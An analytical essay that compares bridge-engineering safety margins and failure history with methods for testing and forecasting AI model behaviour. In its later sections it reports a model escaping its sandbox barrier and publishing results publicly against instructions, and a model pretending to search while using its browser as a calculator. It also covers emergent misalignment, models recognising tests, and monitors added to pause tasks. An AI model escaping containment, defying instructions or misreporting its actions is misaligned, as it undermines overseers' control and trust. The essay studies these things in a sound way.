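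By the same reasoning, the next failure should have come around 2000, and in the 1990s cable-stayed bridges seemed the most likely candidate. Engineers had made them longer and more slender, and some, including the Pont de Normandie in France, had vibrated unexpectedly. Their owners had the vibrations corrected, and no such collapse had occurred when Brady wrote. Petroski instead counted two footbridges as the failures for that period, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris in 1999 and the Millennium Bridge in London in 2000, which swayed under the sideways push of people walking but did not fall. He excluded the fatal collapse of the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis in 2007 because its cause was undersized connecting plates rather than a new type of behaviour. He then named cable-stayed bridges as the most likely candidate for 2030.

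The regular interval is weak evidence. If the first and last dates are fixed at 1847 and 1970 and the other three fall at random between them, the chance that every gap is at least 28 years is

(1 − 4 × 28/123)³ ≈ 0.0007,

or about 1 in 1,400. But Sibly and Walker chose the cases after the accidents had happened. If there were only 20 other notable collapses between those dates, there would be 1,140 ways to pick three of them. On average, 0.8 of those choices would be at least this evenly spaced by chance.

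Their account of how designs fail is much more convincing than the 30-year cycle, because mechanics explains how a neglected effect can grow with size. But they chose cases that had failed. Many engineers must have enlarged a successful type without trouble, and without knowing how many, nobody can say how risky enlarging one is. Engineers who respond to a warning also prevent a failure that would have entered the record, as they may have done with cable-stayed bridges.

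### Surveys of causes

Most failures have more ordinary causes than these. Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023), in *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety*, report that many studies attribute 60–90% of structural failures to human error. Blockley (1977), in *Analysis of Structural Failures*, also found that human error was the dominant cause in a sample of 23 major accidents. That sample is too small to estimate the share precisely. If, say, 18 of the 23 accidents were due to error, the 95% interval for the underlying share would be from just under 60% to just over 90%.

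The share of failures attributed to human error also depends on what people count as error. The Royal Commission attributed the Quebec collapse to errors of judgement by two engineers, but it also found that the profession knew too little about steel columns. One survey could therefore count Quebec as human error and another as a gap in theory. Ren and colleagues complain that investigators often stop once they have found an error, without asking which working conditions led someone to make it.

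There is more agreement that better calculation of known effects would have prevented few failures. The engineer Joachim Scheer, quoted in The Happy Pontist's *Failed Bridges* (2010), says he found hardly any modern case that more detailed calculation could have prevented. Either the calculation had left out some possibility altogether, or someone had done something that looks grossly rash in hindsight. The Bragg Report, which Ren and colleagues quote, similarly found hardly any failure caused by a problem beyond the technology of its time.

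Ren and colleagues describe a list by A. S. Nowak of ways such errors can affect a calculation. An error may change the distribution of a known quantity, introduce a new quantity, alter the condition for failure, or create a new limit state. A margin works best when the error only changes a known quantity. Quebec's extra weight raised the stresses by 7%, which a real factor of 1.7 would easily have absorbed. When an error creates a new limit state, as at Tacoma Narrows, a margin against the old ones may be irrelevant.

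Ren and colleagues quote another researcher, D. E. Allen, who calls safety factors "essentially ineffective" against most failures due to human error. That is a fair description of the failures, but investigators see only the errors that the factor did not absorb. If it had absorbed nine errors out of every ten, the surveys would look the same. Failures are certainly rare. Melchers (1995), in *Human Errors and Structural Reliability*, writes that the risk of death from the failure of a structure in use is very low. (This excludes collapses during construction, such as those at Quebec and Melbourne.)

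### Old bridges loaded until they failed

Engineers can avoid some of this bias by breaking bridges that have not failed. In *Failure tests on concrete bridges*, Bagge, Popescu and Elfgren reviewed 40 tests on 30 bridges, the earliest from 1952. Most of the bridges had deteriorated or were no longer needed because of new roads. Engineers usually pushed down on them with hydraulic jacks until the bridges could carry no more load.

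The bridges were generally stronger than the usual calculations predicted, though by very different amounts:

| Bridge and part | Calculated failure | Measured strength ÷ calculated strength |
|---|---|---|
| Elk River, USA, girders | Bending | 1.08 |
| Smedstua, Norway, slab | Bending | 1.12 |
| Tingstad, Sweden, girders | Bending | 1.18 |
| Kiruna, Sweden, girders | Shear | 1.29 |
| Kiruna, Sweden, deck slab | Punching | 2.20 |
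| Smedstua, Norway, slab | Shear | 2.33 |
| Baandee, Australia, slab over a pier | Punching | 2.95 |
| Baandee, Australia, slab in an end span | Shear | 0.87 |

In a shear failure, one part of the concrete slides past another along a diagonal crack. In a punching failure, a column or a concentrated load pushes through the slab. In these examples, engineers predicted bending strength to within about 20%, but predicted shear and punching strength much less accurately.

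Engineers expected Baandee's end spans to fail in bending when tested. The slab cracked and sagged gradually, as expected, but then suddenly failed in shear. For the first of these tests, a detailed computer analysis that ignored shear had predicted 101% of the load the slab bore. It was almost exactly right about the load but wrong about how the slab would fail. A later calculation of the shear strength gave 115% of the measured load, so engineers relying on it would have approved a load that the slab could not carry.

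In 11 of the 40 tests (about 28%), the bridge failed in a way that engineers had not predicted. This is the nearest thing to a count of what happens when engineers overlook a way for a bridge to fail. The bridges were still generally stronger than calculated. But Bagge and colleagues say that most of the surprises occurred because engineers had paid too little attention to shear and punching, which were already known, so the tests provide little evidence about effects that nobody has modelled.

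Much of the extra strength didn't come from the safety factor either. The concrete in the Örnsköldsvik railway bridge in Sweden was more than twice as strong as its designers had assumed 51 years earlier. In other bridges, kerbs that engineers had left out of the calculations carried load, and parts that yielded passed some of their load to others. A slab may also act partly as a flat arch, which the usual formulas ignore. Unmodelled effects mostly helped these ordinary bridges, but they destroyed the bridges at Tacoma Narrows and the Dee.

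The safety factor adds to this hidden strength. The Smedstua slab failed at 4.9 times the traffic load assumed in its design. The Örnsköldsvik bridge, which engineers had strengthened before the test, carried 6.5 times its permitted axle load.

The sample has other limits. Some of the strongest bridges are missing because engineers couldn't break them. They tried twice with the Ruytenschildt Bridge in the Netherlands, using more powerful equipment the second time. On the other hand, most of the tested bridges were in good condition, and many of the loads were unlike real traffic. No bridge had an average span over 40 metres, so the sample provides little evidence about designs at the limits of experience. Even if no bridge had failed below its design load, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3/40, or 7.5%, on the failure rate, which is far too high to check the much smaller notional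 probabilities in design codes.

### When a margin covers an unmodelled effect

Nobody knows how often a margin has saved a structure from an effect that nobody had modelled. If a bridge was built to carry twice its expected load and an unforeseen effect uses up a third of the spare strength, the bridge stands, and usually nobody investigates. The Carola Bridge, for example, had enough spare strength to stand for decades while its tendons corroded. If the city had demolished it in 2023 to build a wider one, few people would have known that the margin had been protecting them. Marx also found extensive corrosion in the two neighbouring sections, which were still standing, but he examined them only because the third section had fallen.

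Visible movement reveals other cases in which a safety margin prevented a failure. Walkers made the Millennium Bridge sway in a way its designers had not expected, but it stayed up, and engineers could correct the sway. Wind moved the Golden Gate Bridge without destroying it. Engineers can't use such cases to calculate how often margins prevent failures, because they don't know how many unforeseen effects caused no visible movement.

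The evidence is better on which unmodelled effects a margin can cover. A margin can cover an effect that uses up only part of the spare strength. It can also cover a larger effect if engineers know which members they don't understand, as with the second Quebec Bridge. It fails when the effect keeps growing, as the oscillation did at Tacoma Narrows. After that collapse, engineers added wind-induced oscillation to the effects they check.

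Theory seems to contribute most to the safety of ordinary bridges, since it predicts bending strength well and engineers also rely on it to decide how to use a margin. Correction after failure has contributed most where a design had gone beyond the theory it was based on. Engineers could learn more about how much margins contribute by examining sound structures when their owners demolish them, since those structures would not have been selected for having failed.

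## How far tests of AI models predict behaviour in new conditions

In the load tests on old bridges, engineers usually predicted bending strength to within about 20%. AI developers have no theory like mechanics to predict with, but they can use the statistics of random samples, and a few have forecast how a model would behave and later checked the forecast. Their results are evidence on whether anything besides a theory can justify applying test results to untested conditions.

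### Generalisation bounds

Statistical learning theory is the mathematics of how much worse a model may do on new examples than on those it has already seen. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on that gap. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, give one of the simplest. It requires m independent examples from the same source as the later ones. With probability at least 1 − δ,

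error rate on new examples − error rate on the m examples ≤ √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m].

P is a weight the developer gives to the model before she sees the examples. The weights of all the models she might end up with must add up to no more than 1.

Suppose a developer finishes a model and then tests it on 10,000 new examples. She is considering only one model, so P = 1. If δ is 0.05, the error rate on later examples exceeds the test error rate by at most √(3.0/20,000) = 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. A model that gets 2% of the test wrong will therefore get at most 3.2% of later examples wrong, at the same confidence. This limit does not depend on the model's size or on whether anyone understands it.

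Now suppose she uses those 10,000 examples to pick the best of a million models. Some will do well by luck, so the bound has to be looser. If all the models have equal weight, P is one in a million and the gap can be 2.9 points. Training a network amounts to picking from a vastly larger set. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, and equal weights give a useless result:

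| Models to choose from | ln(1/P) | Largest gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 1.2 |
| A million | 13.8 | 2.9 |
| All settings of a million-parameter network | 22 million | 3,330 |

An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the last bound rules nothing out. Theorists call such bounds vacuous. The developer would need about 1.1 billion examples to bring this one down to 10 percentage points.

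In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found that image networks can memorize random labels. With ten possible labels, a network that has done this gets about 90% of new photographs wrong. The same networks did well on new photographs when the labels were correct. Any bound that depends only on the type of network, the number of examples and the training error must be the same in both cases, so it has to allow a gap of about 90 points between training error and error on new photographs, even when the true gap is small. A shortage of examples alone therefore doesn't explain why such bounds are loose.

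A developer can avoid this by giving more weight to models that fit in a short computer file. Then ln(1/P) is the length of the compressed file in nats (one bit is 0.69 nats). To memorize random labels for 50,000 photographs, a network must store about 50,000 × ln 10 = 115,000 nats, which gives a bound of 107 points. This bound is vacuous, as it should be for random labels. A network that has learned real regularities may compress much further, giving a useful bound.

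### What a bound guarantees for a language model

Language models raise another difficulty, because the words in a text are not independent of one another. The simple bound therefore has to treat each whole document as one example, and modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Finzi and colleagues report that earlier researchers got a non-vacuous bound this way, but only by compressing a model more than a hundredfold, which severely degraded its performance.

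They instead bound the average loss on the next token, given the text before it. Their bound applies to a simplified copy of the model, with rounded parameters and a little probability set aside for every possible token:

loss on new tokens ≤ training loss + C ln V + √(2C) + Σ√C + loss from rounding.

V is the number of possible tokens, C is the compressed size of the model per training token, and Σ reflects how much the loss varies from token to token. The worked example has 50,000 possible tokens, 20 training tokens per parameter and 3 bits per parameter, so C is about 0.1. The four added terms are roughly 1.2, 0.5, 0.03 and 0.1, or 1.8 in total.

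With a training loss of about 2, the loss on new tokens is therefore at most 3.8. The model typically gives the correct token a probability of 13.5% at a loss of 2 and 2.2% at a loss of 3.8, compared with 0.002% for random guessing. The guarantee is loose, but it shows that the model has learned something that carries over to new text. Among the Pythia models, the bound was tighter for larger models.

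However, the bound applies only to new text that is very similar to the old, because it keeps the contexts from the training data and varies only what comes next in them. Finzi and colleagues add that it doesn't cover the quality of the text a model writes, which may matter more to its users.

Better mathematics could tighten these bounds, but they would still depend on the assumption that old and new examples come from the same source, and a developer can't test in advance whether next year's requests will resemble this year's. The safe theorem for steel frames also has conditions, such as ductility, but an engineer can test for ductility before anyone uses the building.

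### Forecasting rare outputs from small samples

Even if the kinds of request stay the same, a deployed model will receive far more of them than any test includes. After 1,000 clean trials, the 3/n rule still allows 300 failures in the next 100,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each trial by measuring how close the model came to failing. Engineers do much the same when they record the strain in a bridge as well as whether it stands.

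For each query, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would produce a particular harmful output. A query with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will nearly always look safe in a single trial. But as the number of queries grows, the highest probability among them tends to rise in a regular way. In this invented example, −ln p for the worst query halves whenever the sample becomes ten times larger:

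| Queries | −ln p for the worst query | Probability p | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.4 | 1 in 100 million | measured |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 4.6 | 1% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.3 | 10% | forecast |

The researchers converted each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). They plotted the ten highest scores in the sample against the logarithm of the sample size at which a score that high should appear, and fitted a straight line to the points. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, and the researchers assumed the one called the Gumbel distribution.

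They tried this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not had the later training that makes a model follow instructions. The queries were attempts to get information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 computer-written queries for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. They also made two other forecasts, and compared all three with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to every score in the sample. The table converts their average errors into factors:

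| Forecast | Typical error, fit to ten highest | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any query | 50 times | 250 times |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 6 times | 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 20 times | 300 times |

The last two rows are for samples of 1,000. The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, and this happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. The advantage over the bell curve was smaller in an experiment on whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers under different instructions from a developer. When no test instruction had made the model favour the bad answer, the forecast of the highest probability was off by an average of 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the bell curve.

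Structural engineers use the same mathematics for wind and floods. Take an invented example in which a site has a gust of 37 metres per second once in 50 years on average and one of 44 once in 500. If yearly maxima follow a Gumbel distribution, each tenfold increase in the interval adds about 7 metres per second. An engineer who thinks strong gusts are six times rarer than they are would then underestimate the 50-year gust by 5.4 metres per second. Wind pressure grows with the square of the speed, so she could cover the mistake by designing for about 30% more pressure. If a developer underestimates the rate of harmful outputs by the same factor, the model produces six times as many as predicted.

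Forecasts of AI behaviour also extrapolate about as far beyond the data as engineers' forecasts do. For the American bridge code, engineers extended two weeks of truck data to 75 years, a factor of almost 2,000. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts up to about 1,000 times the size of the sample, though they point out that companies process billions of queries a day.

Both methods fail if conditions change. A flood record, for example, is a poor guide to future floods once half the valley has been paved. Language models have a further problem because people who want dangerous information change their queries when the first ones fail, whereas wind doesn't adapt to a bridge's weak points. The researchers took their test and deployment queries from the same set and left changes in the queries to later work.

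### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Developers can make tests more like real use by drawing them from real use, but most don't. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 sets of safety tests and found that 81% checked only for risks the designers had defined in advance. Only five of the 210 dealt with well-known machine learning problems that safety testers tend to neglect, such as distribution shift. In 79%, the main or only result was a pass/fail rate, with no measure of how serious a failure was.

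*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method, developed at OpenAI. The researchers take conversations that users had with the previous model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as deceiving the user about which tools it has used. The rate of each kind in these replies is the forecast of its rate after release.

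The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had changed the method slightly after the model came out. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective. Most forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rate. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds of behaviour that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covers, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

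But another of the researchers' predictions was wrong. The simulation did not beat the simplest possible forecast, that every rate would stay as it was under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, it was closer on only 11 of the 20 behaviours, and its average score was no better. Many rates had hardly changed, and for those, the simulation's errors were larger than the change. Of the 11 rates that had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation was closer on 8.

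This gives some support to people who trust gradual release, because forecasting that a new model will behave like the last one works well only if successive models behave similarly. The forecast fails when a new model is very different from the last one.

The worst error concerned what the team calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The team then ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. Most of the largest errors remained, so the cause was a difference between the simulated and real software rather than a change in what users wrote. Without that difference, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Engineers can probably fix much of this, but a mismatch that nobody thought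 important can still spoil a prediction.

The simulation has one clear advantage over traditional tests, which a language model can often recognize as tests. Asked to sort records of its own work into tests and real use, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of each type of traditional test as a test, and only 5.4% of real conversations. Recognizing a test doesn't mean the model behaves differently in it, but the model also reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62–76% of records from tests of misaligned behaviour, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. In the simulated conversations, all the measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use.

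Williams and colleagues warn that a disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. They also warn against taking their results as evidence about models that can suddenly do much more, because old conversations contain few occasions for such models to use their new abilities. OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), presents the method as an addition to targeted tests and deliberate attacks on the model.

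### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, and it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, some of them about harming people or taking over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A version trained on secure code did not show it.

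The size of the effect depends on how researchers measure it. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the best-known rate, 20%, came from eight questions that the original team selected because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions chosen before the experiment, the rate was 6%. The rate also depends on the graders' cut-offs, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that calculating it with a single pair of cut-offs can mix real differences between models with the effects of that choice.

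Later experiments leave little doubt that the effect is real. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it in GPT-4o by training the model on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not produce the effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used 168 questions from outside the training subject and graded eight answers to each. The rate of misaligned answers was 26.8% after fine-tuning on medicine, 34.5% after finance and 27.3% after sports.

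The effect doesn't appear in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters. They counted a model as affected only if training on insecure code made it significantly more misaligned than training on secure code did. GPT-4o was affected, but only two of the 12 open models were affected in both training runs, and those two had more than 200 billion parameters each. Three more were affected in one of the two runs. When the researchers trained the models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 open models became misaligned, perhaps because that subject is closer to the test questions about harm.

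A developer who tested GPT-4o thoroughly, fine-tuned it on the flawed code, and then tested only its programming would have had no reason to expect the change in its other answers. An engineer who alters one girder also changes the forces in other parts of the bridge, but she can calculate the new forces from equilibrium and compatibility. For networks, the practical answer is to repeat all the old tests after any further training, but this would catch the effect only in the behaviours those tests measure. Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment, a loss of truthfulness, or both in 15 training runs. Only 5 of these showed both, so a developer who measured only one would have missed many cases.

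Researchers have since found some ways to anticipate the effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's internal numbers for each question before fine-tuning and used them to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. The predictions accounted for 20–50% of the variation between questions, which reduces the typical error of a prediction by only 11–29%. Wang and colleagues identified a feature inside GPT-4o that they link to toxic characters. It sometimes revealed misalignment before their tests of the model's answers did.

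Developers can also avoid much of the damage by stopping training early. In five of the seven affected runs on code, Schreiber and Goldstein could have stopped before misalignment appeared and kept at least 90% of the skill. In the runs on medicine, this was never possible because misalignment appeared too soon.

Most of these experiments used deliberately bad training data. With data written by people, Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with. So the experiments are weak evidence that ordinary fine-tuning will make a model malicious, but much stronger evidence that developers could not predict how a small change in training would affect behaviour they weren't testing.

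### Tasks longer than the tests

OpenAI had a similar surprise without any deliberately bad data. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods. The model had been through the company's usual tests, but during limited use by staff it did things those tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it.

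Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. In one case, it spent an hour finding a weakness in the barrier that kept it from outside systems, then published its results on a public website despite instructions to post them only internally. OpenAI also found that the model became worse at remembering instructions as a task went on. OpenAI's existing controls judged one action at a time, so they could allow a series of actions that each looked acceptable but together led to something no user would have approved.

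The persistence that made the model useful had hardly mattered in short tests. Sibly and Walker described the same pattern in bridges, where an effect too small to notice in short spans destroyed longer ones.

OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to follow its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it. Staff then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. The company restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks. This is OpenAI's own account, and the replay mainly shows that the safeguards work on failures the company already knew about. Still, OpenAI found the problem while few people were using the model and the company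 could switch it off, which is how defenders of trial and error say development should go.

Long tasks are also hard to test because testers have few of them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks are that long.

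If a model completes three of five long tasks, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 15% to 95%, which is too wide to tell whether it succeeds more than half the time. Even five successes out of five would show only that the rate is probably above 55%. METR can extend the trend from shorter tasks, but the estimate then depends on the curve it assumes. An engineer whose strain gauge reaches the end of its scale can still calculate the strain from the load, but METR has no equivalent calculation, so it needs longer tasks, which cost more to design and to time with human experts. The time horizon measures ability rather than safety, but a test of whether a model still follows its instructions after a week of work would also need long tasks.

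### Familiar and unfamiliar use

How much a developer can infer from tests depends on how much of the later use is familiar. Suppose tests show that a model fails on 0.1% of familiar requests. Suppose also that 2% of later requests are unfamiliar, and that it fails on 10% of those. The overall failure rate is then

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 10% ≈ 0.3%.

About two thirds of the failures come from the 2% of requests that are unfamiliar, so even making the model perfect on familiar requests would prevent only the other third.

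She has good evidence for the 0.1%. A fresh random sample gives her a bound on it, and OpenAI's results suggest that such rates usually change by less than a factor of 5 between similar models. She can use extreme value theory to roughly estimate how frequently familiar requests produce rare outputs, often to within a factor of ten. After release, she can also estimate the 2% by comparing new requests with old ones.

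Before she has tried such requests, the 10% is hard to estimate, because no theorem limits it and no forecasting method described here predicts it. It could be close to 0.1%, since models often handle new requests well, or much higher, as it was for OpenAI's long-running model.

The model can also change while the requests stay similar to those tested. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many companies build products on a language model that another company maintains and may change without notice. A company may then be relying on test results for a model its product no longer uses.

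Once a developer has measured how a model handles a new kind of request, that kind becomes familiar, so the share of unfamiliar requests shrinks if the model's use settles into a stable pattern. This works well for a model that answers customers' billing questions, but badly for the AI entrepreneur that Byrnes imagined, because its owner would want it to do things nobody had tried.

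## What could serve as a safety margin for an AI system

A developer who can't predict how her model will handle unfamiliar requests could leave a margin for error, as engineers do. In a beam, that margin is the gap between resistance and load effect. An AI developer first has to find two quantities with a comparable gap between them. Companies, regulators and researchers have suggested several pairs.

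### What a margin needs

Structural practice suggests four requirements for a safety margin. One is that the demand on a system and its capacity must be measured on the same scale, as a beam's load effect and resistance are, because a margin compares the two.

Danger must also rise steadily along that scale. Each extra truck on a bridge brings a girder closer to yielding. But a motor running at a floor's natural frequency can do more damage than a faster motor, so a floor that has survived the fastest motor on the market may still fail under a slower one.

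Designers need to know the scatter as well, since two steel ties with the same safety factor can have very different chances of failure.

Finally, the demand must not outgrow the margin before anyone notices. Engine weights on the Baltimore & Ohio doubled about every 16 years, so a bridge that could carry twice the current engine gave its owners about that long to strengthen it.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

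A **capability buffer** is a gap that a developer deliberately leaves between the test result that triggers safeguards and the capability it considers dangerous. Anthropic (2023), which makes the Claude models, included one in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into safety levels and set out what Anthropic had to do before training a model at the next level. A model would reach level 3 if, for example, access to it substantially increased the risk that someone would deliberately cause a catastrophe.

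Anthropic used effective compute to measure the distance to the next level. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have taken if nobody had improved the training methods. A company that doubles its computing power and makes its methods twice as efficient raises its effective compute fourfold.

Anthropic wanted its tests to trigger when a model was still a factor of 6 below the dangerous level. It promised to repeat them after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements made after training. Suppose that danger begins at 600 units of effective compute and the tests trigger at 100. A model tested at 99 units passes. The next test, at 396 units, triggers and leaves a factor of 600/396, or about 1.5. If Anthropic had tested only at every eightfold rise, the model could have reached 792 units before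 the next test, which is above the dangerous level.

If a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training. If it found that a model had already passed the dangerous level, it would lock down access and consider deleting the model.

This scheme does put demand (what the model can do) and capacity (what the existing safeguards can handle) on one scale. But effective compute measures the resources used to train a model, not the capabilities that make it dangerous. An engineer uses equilibrium to convert the weight of a truck into a bending moment. Anthropic had no comparable way to convert effective compute into, say, skill at designing a pathogen. It needed one because testers can set the trigger at a sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute only if they know how a model at that point will score.

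### Why Anthropic dropped the number

In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it did not design its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer. It couldn't predict buffers with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought this posed little risk while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but said it might later need quantitative predictions.

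Some of the tests had also left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. These omissions are dangerous because they make a model look weaker than it is, just as a scale that reads low makes trucks look lighter than they are.

The policy changed as follows:

| Version | What Anthropic had to show | When it had to look again |
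|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Tests that trigger a factor of 6 early have not triggered | Every 4× in effective compute, and every 3 months |
| 2.0, October 2024 | The model is sufficiently far below the threshold | Every 4×, or after 6 months of later improvements |
| 3.4, July 2026 | An overall argument about risk, with no numerical buffer | A report every 3–6 months, with extra analyses for much more capable models |

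Anthropic dropped the factor of 6 because the science of testing was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer", according to the change log in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The equivalent problem in structural engineering is not knowing the scatter.

The versions in between still had a margin, but it was described in words. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required testers to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in the techniques applied to it after training. They were also to leave room for improvements made by someone who stole the model, though according to a footnote the effect of these is very difficult to estimate. If testers couldn't show that the model was far enough below the threshold, Anthropic would act as if the model had crossed it.

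One good rule is to count uncertainty against the model, just as a code writer who is unsure of a steel's strength assumes a low value. The rule became harder to apply in practice. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It didn't have to rely on that judgement alone, because it had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

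Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) came two weeks later and replaced fixed levels with a demand for strong arguments that a model is safe. It also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused while others went on, the least careful companies would set the pace. Under version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model as needed when the company is clearly in the lead, or when all its competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

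Anthropic may be right about the incentives, but the size of its safety margin then depends on its competitors. A bridge designer doesn't face this problem, because the building code applies to the other bidders too. Anthropic itself says the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all the leading developers.

### Other intervals, and the assumption of continuity

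OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* (2023) called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold rise. It also wanted its warning tests to leave an adequate buffer, but did not say how large. A sixfold interval would use up all of Anthropic's sixfold buffer in the worst case. The three companies train similar models in similar ways but chose intervals of 2, 4 and 6, which suggests that they were using judgement, as early engineers did when they picked safety factors.

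All these schemes depend on capability growing without large jumps. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) states this assumption explicitly and calls it approximate continuity. Under this assumption, general capabilities won't leap ahead as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow steadily. If a small increase in inputs could make a harmless model dangerous, testing at every fourfold rise would give little protection.

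The smooth scaling laws for loss are some evidence for continuity, but a dangerous ability can still appear quickly. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps and a model completes each step with the same probability, independently of the others. As that probability rises from 80% to 95%, the chance of completing the whole attack rises from about 1% to 36%. A developer who tests only single steps sees a moderate improvement, while the model's ability to carry out the attack goes from negligible to serious. She can anticipate this by testing whole attacks or by doing this calculation, but only for attacks whose steps she knows.

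The assumption also doesn't limit how fast AI can progress. DeepMind's paper allows for the possibility that AI will accelerate AI research, in which case the inputs would grow faster. The same buffer in effective compute would then run out sooner.

### How growth uses up a buffer

If a quantity doubles every T months, it takes T × log₂(k) months to grow by a factor of k. With a doubling time of four months, a factor of 4 lasts eight months. Faster growth shortens every buffer in proportion:

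| Factor left | Months it lasts, doubling every 4 months | Months it lasts, doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 5.2 |

Anthropic explains doubling the rate of progress with the example of effective compute growing 9-fold in a year, or doubling about every 3.8 months. Twice that rate would be 81-fold growth in a year. Railway engines took about fifty times as long to double in weight as the four months in the table.

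Testing at fixed intervals of time therefore gives weaker protection than testing at fixed intervals of growth. In six months, the longest gap between Anthropic's regular reports, effective compute would grow 3-fold at the slower of these two rates and 9-fold at the faster, which is more than the entire old buffer. The policy's extra analyses for much more capable models should help, but they are required only after Anthropic notices that a model is much more capable.

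In 2026, OpenAI crossed such a gap in about seven months. Its framework has two levels for dangerous hacking skills. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI first treated a launch as High in February, as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level, according to *Path to Astra*. If the February model had not quite reached High, the crossing took less than seven months. OpenAI defines the levels in words, so the gap between them can't be expressed as a numerical factor.

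### A threshold that Anthropic met by forecast

Growth is itself the subject of one of Anthropic's thresholds. Version 3.4 of the policy counts the threshold for automated research as met if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, with further acceleration likely to follow. (Models that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost would also meet it.)

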